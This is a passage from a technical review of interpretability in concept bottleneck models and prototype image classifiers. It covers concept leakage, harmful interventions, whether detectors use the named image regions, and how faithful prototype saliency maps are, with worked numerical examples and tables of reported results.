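Other designs keep the scores as single numbers and send the extra information around them. A hybrid CBM gives the last layer some unnamed units alongside the concept scores. The variant of post-hoc CBM with a direct path adds a second term to each logit, computed from the backbone's features:

logit = (weighted sum of concept scores) + (residual computed from the features).

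Suppose the concepts give 2.35 for "wren" and 0.40 for "finch", as in the first table of invented numbers, and the residual adds −1.00 and +1.50. The totals are 1.35 and 1.90, so the model predicts "finch", but an explanation that listed only the concept contributions would support "wren".

### The case for benign leakage

Most papers treat leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this in a position paper, arguing that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. On this view, researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it.

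Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the representation that an intervention leaves alone, such as the unnamed units of a hybrid CBM. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

R must hold all the information about the class that is in the image but missing from the listed concepts. In the four-species example, an unnamed unit that records crown color would be enough.

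The second is localization. For a hybrid CBM, it requires that

I(Y; ĉᵢ | R, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i stands for all concepts except concept i. The "striped chest" score must add as much to what the other scores and R reveal about the class as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the unnamed units also recorded the stripes, the score would add nothing, and the last layer could ignore any correction to it.

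Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to encourage sufficiency with an extra loss, called L_int, which is the task loss after every concept has received its true value. With an ideal last layer, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C), which must be large for sufficiency to hold. No such proof exists for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value a person supplies is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

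A test with an ordinary network supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of the network's units and used L_int in training, overwriting these units with true concept values but without training the network to predict the concepts. Afterwards, correcting the units improved accuracy. The units' own values also predicted the concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

The main example, a hybrid CBM for CUB with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, was far more accurate than an independently trained CBM with the same concepts. When trained with L_int, it detected the concepts about as well (an area of 0.937, compared with 0.939), and its accuracy rose as it received true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that an average of 4.31 were the same. Two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their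 random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid CBM trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why a leaky model should count as less interpretable if it uses the concepts in nearly the same way as an independent one.

The comparison of weights is weaker than it looks because it ranks weights individually. Even if each of the 500 unnamed units has a small weight, together they could outweigh five concepts. The hybrid model was so much more accurate than the independent one that these units must contribute a great deal to its predictions.

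### When a correct intervention makes the prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions do not prevent harmful interventions. They define the harm of an intervention as the increase in average task loss when some concepts are set to their true values and everything else stays the same. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision.

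The proof constructs a model in which the unnamed unit makes sense only in combination with the detector's original output, including its mistakes. Let the listed concept c and the missing concept u each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The quantity to predict is c + b × u, where b is a large number. The detector's output ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. The unnamed unit z records whether ĉ and u differ, with 1 for "differ" and 0 for "same". The last layer can then recover u by checking whether ĉ and z differ, and it predicts

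ĉ + b × (1 if ĉ and z differ, otherwise 0).

If b = 10 and an image has c = 1 and u = 1, the right answer is 11. Suppose the detector wrongly outputs ĉ = 0. Then ĉ and u differ, so z is 1. Since ĉ and z also differ, the model predicts 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. Now a person corrects ĉ to 1. But z is still 1, so ĉ and z no longer differ. The model therefore treats the missing concept u as 0 and predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 10.

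The correction raises the average squared error over all images from p to b²p, but sufficiency falls short by only the uncertainty about whether the detector has made a mistake. With p = 0.001 and b = 1,000, the average squared error rises from 0.001 to 1,000, while the shortfall in sufficiency is about 0.01 bits.

The theorem is less of a reversal than it may seem, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone can guarantee useful interventions, since the last layer also matters. The example also has only one listed concept, so correcting it corrects them all, which is the situation L_int trains for. Verghese and colleagues object that in practice people will rarely check every concept, and that L_int does not constrain what happens when they correct only a few.

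They therefore propose a second loss, L_mono. At each training step, it picks a random set of concepts to correct and one more concept to correct after them. It then adds

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

If giving the extra concept its true value raises the task loss from 0.70 to 0.74, the penalty is 0.04. If the loss falls, the penalty is zero. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the last layer but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

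Verghese and colleagues measured harm on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 attributes, using the labels for individual photographs. Their hybrid CBMs had a fixed CLIP backbone, 32 unnamed units and a linear last layer. They corrected each model's concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders.

Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. Training with L_int meant that the corrections lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the loss was above its starting value at some point. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4%, and the average largest increase during correction fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy before any correction was about 78% in all three cases. Corrections did more harm with concept lists that left out more information about the species.

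These harms are common but very small. The task loss is −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct species, so an increase of 0.0198 means that this probability typically falls by about 2% of its value, and an increase of 0.0054 by about half a percent. The 91.2% includes any increase above 0.00000001. The harm could be larger for individual photographs, but the averages don't suggest that correcting a few concepts usually makes the prediction much worse.

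The benefits of corrections were just as small. With L_int, supplying the true values of 50 concepts lowered the loss by only 0.0019. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model gained much more from corrections, but it received voted labels, which carry more information about the species, and its training gave L_int five times the weight. How much interventions help a leaky model may therefore depend heavily on the labels and the training.

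### Useful corrections and faithful explanations

Both sides of this dispute mostly measure whether the model is accurate and whether corrections improve it, which doesn't settle whether an explanation reflects what the model used. Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can perform well under intervention despite leakage, although poor performance is a sure sign of it. A CEM can respond well to every correction and still base much of its prediction on unnamed information in its vectors. Training with L_mono likewise teaches a model to respond well to corrections without limiting how much the unnamed units contribute.

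Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, so a leaky model loses nothing by giving partial explanations. But this confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct label. If two bird species differ only in crown color, and crown color isn't a listed concept, a model without leakage gives each species 50%. The listed concepts fully explain that prediction, although they can't determine the bird's true species. A leaky model might give the correct species 95%, which is a better prediction, but the listed concepts no longer fully explain it.

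Where the extra information enters also affects how faithful the explanation is. If it enters through a residual path, the explanation can list its contribution separately, as in "named concepts +2.35, unnamed features −1.00", so a reader knows how much of the logit the concepts leave unexplained. If the same information is hidden in whether the striped chest score is 0.91 or 0.97, the explanation attributes it to the striped chest.

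## Do concept detectors look at the part of the image they name?

A detector for "red wing" can match its training labels without using any pixels from the wing, because the labels only indicate which photographs contain the concept, not where it is. If nearly every red-winged bird in the training set also has a black head and stands in a marsh, the head or the marsh predicts the label about as well as the wing does.

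Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, derive a limit on the error of such a detector. Suppose a network knows some of the bird's other concepts and has s clues such as "if the head is black, the wing is red". Each clue is right at least a fraction 1 − α of the time and applies to at least a fraction β of the images. A detector that follows the first clue that applies has an error of at most

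α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten clues that are 95% reliable and each apply to 30% of the images, this error bound is 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 8%. The proof assumes the clues are independent, but a bird's features are not, so the true error could be higher. With CUB's majority-vote labels, the species determines every label, so one clue is enough.

### Saliency maps

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Another kind, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image (here, random noise) to the photograph.

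In their examples from CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". This happened with both joint and independent training. The concept detector in an independently trained CBM never receives the class labels, so preventing the task loss from shaping the concept scores doesn't ensure that they are based on the right part of the image.

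The maps are limited evidence, though. A gradient can be near zero on a red wing because the score is already close to 1 and more red wouldn't raise it. The maps are also approximations that may be unfaithful, unlike the exact pixel contributions in FaCT. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Changing the image and recomputing the score is a more direct test.

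### Changing pixels outside the region

Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. For "red wing", this would be the pixels of the wing. For a concept such as overall shape, it may be the whole image, in which case there is no particular location to check.

They measure a detector's dependence on other pixels in three ways:

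- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in a concept's score that they can produce by altering only pixels outside its region, averaged over the concepts.
- **Locality intervention** compares real images in which a concept has the same true value, and takes the largest difference between its scores.
- **Locality masking** compares the effect of blacking out the concept's own region with the effect of blacking out the region of an unrelated concept.

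If altering the background lowers a "red wing" score from 0.95 to 0.15, the locality leakage for that concept is 0.80. Despite its name, this measure is about where a score comes from, not the extra information it contains. The second measure is less specific than the first because two red wings can also look different.

### Failures in data without shortcuts

The synthetic images contain one, two, four or eight shapes in fixed positions. The concepts label the shape in each position as a triangle or a square. Each shape is chosen independently, so the shape in one position gives no information about the shapes in the others.

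Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and all of them predicted the concepts and classes perfectly. Yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks. Leakage also rose with depth when they held constant either the number of parameters or the size of the area each feature depends on.

This is probably because the networks had only seen triangles and squares in the other positions. Training didn't require them to use those positions, but it also didn't teach them to ignore unfamiliar patterns there. A search for the most damaging pattern can exploit this. When Raman and colleagues penalized large changes to the image, locality leakage fell, but they still found slight changes that altered a score almost completely.

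This doesn't mean that the networks normally used the wrong shape. The masking results, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest that the basic CBM mostly used the right one:

| Images and model | Change after masking the concept's region | Change after masking another region |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic, concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
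| CUB, Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the concepts are ten kinds of object. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because their locality leakage on the synthetic images was lower, at 0.724 compared with 1.000 for the CBM. The masking results weigh against this recommendation, since hiding the wrong shape affected the embedding model's scores almost as much as hiding the right one. However, the masking results for the synthetic images should be treated with some caution because, according to the table's caption, masking is redundant for those images and was not evaluated on them.

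On CUB, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. The average change is small partly because it includes absent concepts, whose scores may already be near zero. But even masks that covered much of the photograph barely changed confident predictions about the tail.

Saralajew and colleagues tested only concepts that were present. When they blurred the relevant part of the bird, a concept embedding model's score for the concept fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, an effect that someone reading the concept scores would hardly have noticed.

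### Which training choices help

Training on more combinations of concepts made scores more consistent between images with the same true concept value. With half of the available combinations, Raman and colleagues' second measure fell to 0.06 on the synthetic images with eight shapes and to about 0.14 on CUB and COCO. Leaving out combinations also removed training images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more data.

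Shallower convolutional networks had lower locality leakage, but changes to training helped little. Stopping early or strongly penalizing large weights reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy. Training on deliberately altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that ordinary CBMs can use the right region. Its synthetic images show three playing cards, and each card is a concept. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, saliency maps placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the correct card for most concepts. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, which is about chance level.

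In another version, every hand of the same class contained the same three cards. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the labels which was which. For most concepts, the maps highlighted the wrong cards. With chest X-rays, the results were mixed even when each image had its own labels, but the maps differed between concepts. When all images in a class shared the same labels, the maps highlighted similar areas for every concept present.

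Saralajew and colleagues found the same effect of labels when they tested their single-patch model on CUB. The images were 224 pixels wide, and each score came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The table shows how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on majority-vote labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
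| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Labels for individual photographs moved many scores toward the right part, but tails and legs remained a problem.

### How often the peak falls on the right part

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the comparison to eight backbones. They drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's saliency map. For each concept, they then calculated the percentage of images with that concept in which the labeled body part lay inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score is the average of these percentages over concepts.

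The original CBM scored between 11.7 and 26.2. If the images were the usual 224 pixels wide, the box covers 16% of the image, so these scores are not far from what a randomly placed box would get. Label-free CBMs scored 12.0 to 32.3 and post-hoc CBMs 10.7 to 46.4. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from one photograph, the probability a CBM gave "gray forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

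One proposed reason that concept detectors look at the wrong part of an image is average pooling, which merges the features of all regions before the model predicts any concept. An alternative method compares prototypes with each cell of the feature grid, as in ProtoPNet, and predicts concepts from the highest similarities. Extra losses encourage the feature grid to keep the image's layout and concepts about the same body part to use the same place. With a ResNet-34 backbone, this method had a trustworthiness score of 70.5, compared with 21.1 for the original CBM, and a species accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.1%.

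The comparison somewhat favors the new model because its maps come from prototype similarities, which one of the losses trains directly, while the other models' maps come from a separate saliency method. Prototype networks also have the problem that a high similarity in a grid cell may not mean that the evidence lies there. A second test is more convincing because blacking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy more in the full model than in the version without the extra losses.

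### Assigning each concept to a region

Other designs use vision-language models to decide where in the image a concept belongs. *Show and Tell* (2025) keeps a grid of scores for each concept and trains each cell to match the similarity between the concept and the corresponding part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to compare crops of the image with each concept's phrase. It then trains a prototype for each concept and encourages the concept's score to depend on the regions most similar to that prototype.

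When Jeon and colleagues blacked out a concept's region in CUB photographs, their model kept 79% of its score for that concept. Label-free CBM kept 87% and VLG-CBM kept 90%, although VLG-CBM learns from boxes drawn around the concepts. A box can supply the right label without forcing the detector to use the pixels inside it. The percentages overstate the problem because the scores first pass through a function that turns 0 into 0.5. For Label-free CBM, 0 is the average score over the training images, so a score could fall from 2 to 0 and still keep 57% of its transformed value.

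*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) fixes the connection between concepts and body parts in advance. The model computes one feature vector for each of 12 parts as a weighted average over the image's patches. Wing concepts receive only the wing vector, and beak concepts only the beak vector. An extra loss moves the center of each part's weights toward the part's labeled position.

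| Training images with labeled part positions | Highest weight on or next to the part | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

In the first row, the "wing" vector usually came from somewhere other than the wing, so a fixed connection is not enough. Labeling part positions in 27 photographs fixed much of this, which makes the method practical for anyone who can spend a few hours labeling. Accuracy hardly changed, so it is a poor indicator of whether the concepts come from the right place.

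A concept detector can put its weight on the right patch and still use information from elsewhere in the image. The backbone is a transformer, so the vector for a wing patch can already contain information about the head. Blurring the head and checking whether the wing scores change would test this. Leakage can also occur when the weights are in the right place. In one comparison, joint training placed the weights correctly more often than sequential training (70.8% compared with 64.2%), but its concept scores contained roughly twice as much information about the species.

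A backbone that processes each patch separately gives a stronger guarantee that detectors use local evidence, but it lowers accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced a standard backbone with one limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, concept accuracy under majority-vote labels fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. With 9-by-9 patches, it fell to 76.2%. A linear species classifier trained on the concept scores fell from 72% accuracy to 43% and then to 16%. The standard backbone probably got some of its extra accuracy from species cues elsewhere in the image, but a very small patch also can't contain a whole wing pattern.

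### When context is legitimate evidence

People also infer things they can't see. If a branch hides a bird's tail, a birdwatcher may conclude from the rest of the plumage that the tail is white. If 95% of birds with this plumage have white tails, a "white tail" score of 0.95 is a good estimate, and using it can improve the prediction. This justifies the prediction as long as the birds the model encounters resemble those in its training data.

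The argument is weaker when the tail is visible, because a birdwatcher could see that this particular bird has a dark one. Masking the tail can't show whether a detector uses it, because a detector that uses both the tail and the plumage might still give a high score when the tail is hidden. A better test would change only the visible tail's color. Training on majority-vote labels makes a detector less likely to pass that test, since the labels assign the usual color even to birds that differ from it.

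Even when the inference is correct, the explanation can mislead. Suppose a model infers the color of the wing, back, belly, tail and crown from the head alone, and the head makes "wren" four times as likely as "finch". The five scores then rest on one observation, and the odds are 4 to 1. A reader who takes them for five separate observations, each favoring the wren by 4 to 1, would multiply the odds and get 1,024 to 1.

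Raman and colleagues reject the use of context because it blurs the separation between concepts and classes. Saralajew and colleagues are more permissive and ask whether the evidence behind a concept matches what a user expects. By that standard, "white tail, inferred from the head" could be a faithful explanation, but "white tail" alone would not be.

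## Does the highlighted patch contain the evidence a prototype network used?

A prototype network compares feature vectors, but its explanation shows patches of photographs. Drawing these patches requires a rule for which pixels a vector describes. In ProtoPNet and many later networks, this rule does not account for how the backbone computed the vector, so the highlighted patch may not contain the evidence that produced the match.

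### How the patch gets its outline

Chen and colleagues enlarge ProtoPNet's grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest values. Enlarging the grid blends each similarity with its neighbors. If the selected pixels form a compact square, it is about 50 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. ProtoTree sets every similarity except the highest to zero before enlarging the grid, so its patch always surrounds the best-matching cell.

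This procedure assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) disproves this as a general rule with a tiny network of two convolutional layers. Each output of a convolutional layer is a weighted sum of a small window of inputs, here 3 by 3. In both layers, only the window's top-left weight is nonzero, so each output copies the value diagonally above and to the left. The input is a 3-by-3 image with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first layer moves the 1 to the center. The second layer skips every other position and moves the 1 to the bottom-right corner of a 2-by-2 grid. The enlarged grid therefore highlights the bottom right, although the value came from the top left.

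Trained networks rarely have such lopsided weights, but they have many more layers. With 3-by-3 windows, an output's receptive field, the area it depends on, is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. It grows faster when layers skip positions, and in the deep backbones that ProtoPNet uses, it can cover the whole photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) report in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it. In a vision transformer, attention can combine information from all patches in the first block.

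### Changing only the pixels outside the box

A large receptive field lets distant pixels affect a match, but their influence may be small in practice. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this with an attack in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels. They then altered only pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that similarity. If the match depended only on pixels inside the box, the similarity would not change.

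Let x be the original photograph and x′ the altered one. Let g be the prototype's highest similarity on the grid, and r the number of prototypes from other classes with a higher similarity than this one. Sacha and colleagues average three measures over the photographs:

- location change: 1 − (area shared by the boxes for x and x′) / (area covered by at least one of them)
- activation change: (g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)
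- rank change: r(x′) − r(x)

A fourth measure is the loss of accuracy in percentage points. For scale, a box that slides sideways by 14% of its width has a location change of about 24%.

The table shows results for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, each followed by the best version that Sacha and colleagues trained to resist the attack.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
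|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, adapted | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, adapted | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, adapted | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
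| ProtoTree, adapted | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

All four original networks depended on pixels outside the box. But the attack searches for the most damaging change, so it doesn't show how much those pixels matter in an ordinary photograph.

Comparisons between networks are also difficult because the networks use different similarity formulas. ProtoPNet's logarithm makes the scores of close matches very sensitive to small changes in distance. When the squared distance rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the similarity falls by more than a fifth, from about 3.93 to 3.04. TesNet was just as robust without its special training losses, so Sacha and colleagues suspect its similarity function is responsible. That could mean its features are more local, or only that its scores change less for the same change in features. Measuring loss of accuracy avoids this problem, and by that measure TesNet's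 advantage over ProtoPNet is much smaller (5.8 points compared with 8.2). Elhadri and colleagues also caution that the benchmark is a proxy and may not carry over to comparisons across several models.

### Training the network to use the box

The adapted versions change training in one or both of two ways. The first adds an alignment loss. The network processes each photograph a second time with every pixel outside the highlighted region set to zero, and the loss is the distance between the two similarity maps, ‖s − s′‖. The extra pass makes training about 40% longer. The second change, masking, covers between one and six random rectangles with gray or noise, or adds noise to them, in half of the training photographs.

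For ProtoPNet on CUB, masking alone reduced the rank change from 13.5 to 1.8 and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. The alignment loss alone reduced the activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy under attack was 66.5%, slightly lower than the original network's. The loss applies only to prototypes of the photograph's class, so other prototypes can probably still respond to the altered background.

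On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, masking alone barely helped. The alignment loss alone cut the activation change from 28.4% to 1.7%, but the attack still lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. With masking and the alignment loss together, the attack lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A stable similarity map for one prototype is therefore weak evidence that the prediction as a whole depends on the highlighted regions.

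### Tracing a match back to pixels

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and draws a better map. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, proposed prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which follows the computation backward. Suppose that a prototype's highest similarity is 5. PRP first assigns all 5 to the best-matching cell. It then divides this amount among the positions of the cell's vector in proportion to

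1 / (squared difference from the prototype + ε).

If the squared differences at two positions are 0.01 and 0.04, their amounts are 4 and 1. PRP then works backward through the backbone to the pixels, dividing each unit's amount among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Pixels that weakened the match don't appear on the map.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether ProtoPNet's own maps reveal a misleading cue. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The network recognized 100% of test stop signs with the square and only 6.5% of those without it. Based on ProtoPNet's maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might have learned the square. Deleting them lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but retraining only the last layer raised it again to 88.8%, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at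 38.2%. The remaining prototypes must therefore also have contained information about the square.

In a second version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. ProtoPNet's maps again linked two prototypes to the square, but deleting them did not change the results for signs with the square. PRP highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, to varying degrees. PRP also did better in a test that added a photograph's pixels to a random image in order of relevance. Similarity to the prototype rose faster with PRP's ordering than with ProtoPNet's.

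Xu-Darme and colleagues ran the opposite test. They masked up to 2% of each photograph, starting with the pixels a map ranked highest, and measured how much of the original similarity remained. They stopped at 2% to avoid giving the network images unlike those it was trained on. Besides PRP, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table, calculated from their scores, shows the average share of the similarity that remained for patches of test photographs.

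| Network and images | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |

All of these networks use a ResNet-50 backbone. Masking the pixels that ProtoTree's own map ranked highest had almost no effect on the match. The difference between maps was smallest for the cropped birds, which fill most of the image, so even an imprecise map is likely to highlight part of the bird.

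An inaccurate map can also suggest a bias that the network doesn't have. In ProtoTree's enlarged maps, 35.4% of the prototypes appeared to show the background, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted pixels were on the bird. The share was 8.7% with SmoothGrad and 0.5%, or a single prototype, with PRP. These two better methods disagree considerably, so the true share is uncertain. But the green leaf that Nauta and colleagues presented as evidence of background bias in ProtoTree may partly result from how they drew the prototype.

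*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP to show prototypes because enlarging the grid relies on the backbone preserving the image's layout.

### Maps that add up

Wolf and colleagues wanted maps whose pixel values add up exactly to the quantity they explain, as Shapley values do. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from revealing it, over all possible orders of revealing the pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels and the output is 0 with both hidden, 1 with only the first revealed, 2 with only the second revealed and 5 with both revealed. The first pixel adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The second adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to the full output of 5.

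A photograph has too many possible orders for an exact calculation. Wolf and colleagues approximate it by treating the hidden pixels as random noise and computing how the noise's mean and variance pass through the network. They also remove ProtoPNet's logarithm, so each logit is a weighted sum of squared distances.

One test of the maps removed the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's own training photograph and measured how far the features moved from the prototype. On birds, the score was 3.72 for the Shapley maps and 0.0004 for ProtoPNet's maps. Xu-Darme and colleagues found much smaller differences between maps, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test and the model.

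The Shapley maps covered most of the photograph, including large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a small crop can't represent a prototype, and acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret. But Xu-Darme and colleagues tested ProtoPNet's prototypes on the training photographs they came from, and found that masking less than 2% of the pixels reduced the similarity to under a fifth of its original value. They take this as a sign that these prototypes depend on a small area.

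Both findings can be true. A prototype's squared distance to its own training patch is 0, which gives a similarity of about 9.2. With 128 features, the squared distance could be as high as 128, but the similarity falls to a fifth of 9.2 by the time the squared distance reaches 0.19. Masking a few important pixels may therefore be enough to spoil a close match, even if the match also depends weakly on much of the photograph.

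A better map can show that a "wing" prototype also depends on the head, but it doesn't separate the two, so readers still can't attribute the similarity to the wing alone.

### Encoding each region alone

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) proposed a direct test for transformers. For each region that an explanation highlights, they pass only that region's patches through the network, along with the extra vectors that a transformer uses to summarize the image. Attention then can't draw on any other patches. If a wing's features contain only evidence from the wing, isolating the wing should change little.

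They applied this to existing models on CUB, including a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone. PDiscoFormer divides objects into parts it discovers during training. Zhu and colleagues' model builds part prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network. Sum-of-Parts already encodes groups of patches separately. The last column shows accuracy after Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the final blocks and the classifier with isolated regions.

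| Model | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The part and prototype models lost between 33 and 82 points, while Sum-of-Parts lost only 5.

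Tomczyk and colleagues also measured how changes to the pixels affect the evidence credited to each part. Let e be that evidence in the original photograph. They compute two ratios, summed over parts:

- dependence on other parts = Σ |e with all other parts removed − e| / Σ |e|
- retained evidence = Σ |e with the part itself removed| / Σ |e|

Suppose two parts have evidence of 4 and 2. If these values become 3 and 2.5 when all other parts are removed, the first ratio is (1 + 0.5)/6, or 25%. If they become 3.5 and 1.5 when the part itself is removed, the second ratio is (3.5 + 1.5)/6, or 83%. The table shows the results when the average color replaced the removed pixels.

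| Model | Dependence on other parts | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 1.7% | 11.6% |

In the examples illustrated by Tomczyk and colleagues, existing models kept 75% to 95% of a part's evidence after the part was masked. Across 200 test photographs in which color, blur or noise replaced the part, the part and prototype models kept 62% to 108%. A figure above 100% means that the evidence increased after masking.

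Tomczyk and colleagues attribute the retained evidence to the rest of the image, but that can't fully explain the result for ProtoViT, whose evidence changed by only 9.8% when the rest of the image was removed. The part and its surroundings may each be enough to produce a high score, or the score may have a high minimum that even a gray patch reaches. In both cases, the score is a poor guide to what the part contributed, but only the first involves evidence from elsewhere in the image.

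### A sum of parts and pairs

Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that encodes regions in isolation from the start. It finds the object and divides it into up to six parts without using part labels. A transformer encodes each part from its own patches, with their positions shifted to center the part, so that a wing's position in the photograph doesn't affect its features.

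Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a contrast between the head and the breast. The model therefore passes the partly processed patches of each pair of parts through the last few blocks together. Six parts form 15 pairs. Each pair gets a separate term, which doesn't change the features of either part.

Each class c has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. The terms for part k and for the pair of parts u and v are

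part term = s × wₖ × (cosine similarity to the prototype − 1),

pair term = (s′ / number of pairs) × (cosine similarity to the prototype − 1).

Here s and s′ are learned constants, and wₖ is the part's share of the object's area. The logit for class c is the sum of all the terms. A perfect match contributes 0, and worse matches contribute negative amounts. For example, let s be 20 and let the wing cover 30% of the bird. If the wing's similarity is 0.9 for wren and 0.7 for finch, its terms are −0.6 and −1.8, so the wing favors wren by 1.2.

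With a very large backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. It averaged 94.3% over 11 datasets, slightly above the 93.7% of the best existing model whose regions are not isolated. Part of this advantage comes from the backbone. With a backbone the same size as that model's, IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0%, but it still scored higher on CUB (90.7% compared with 89.2%).

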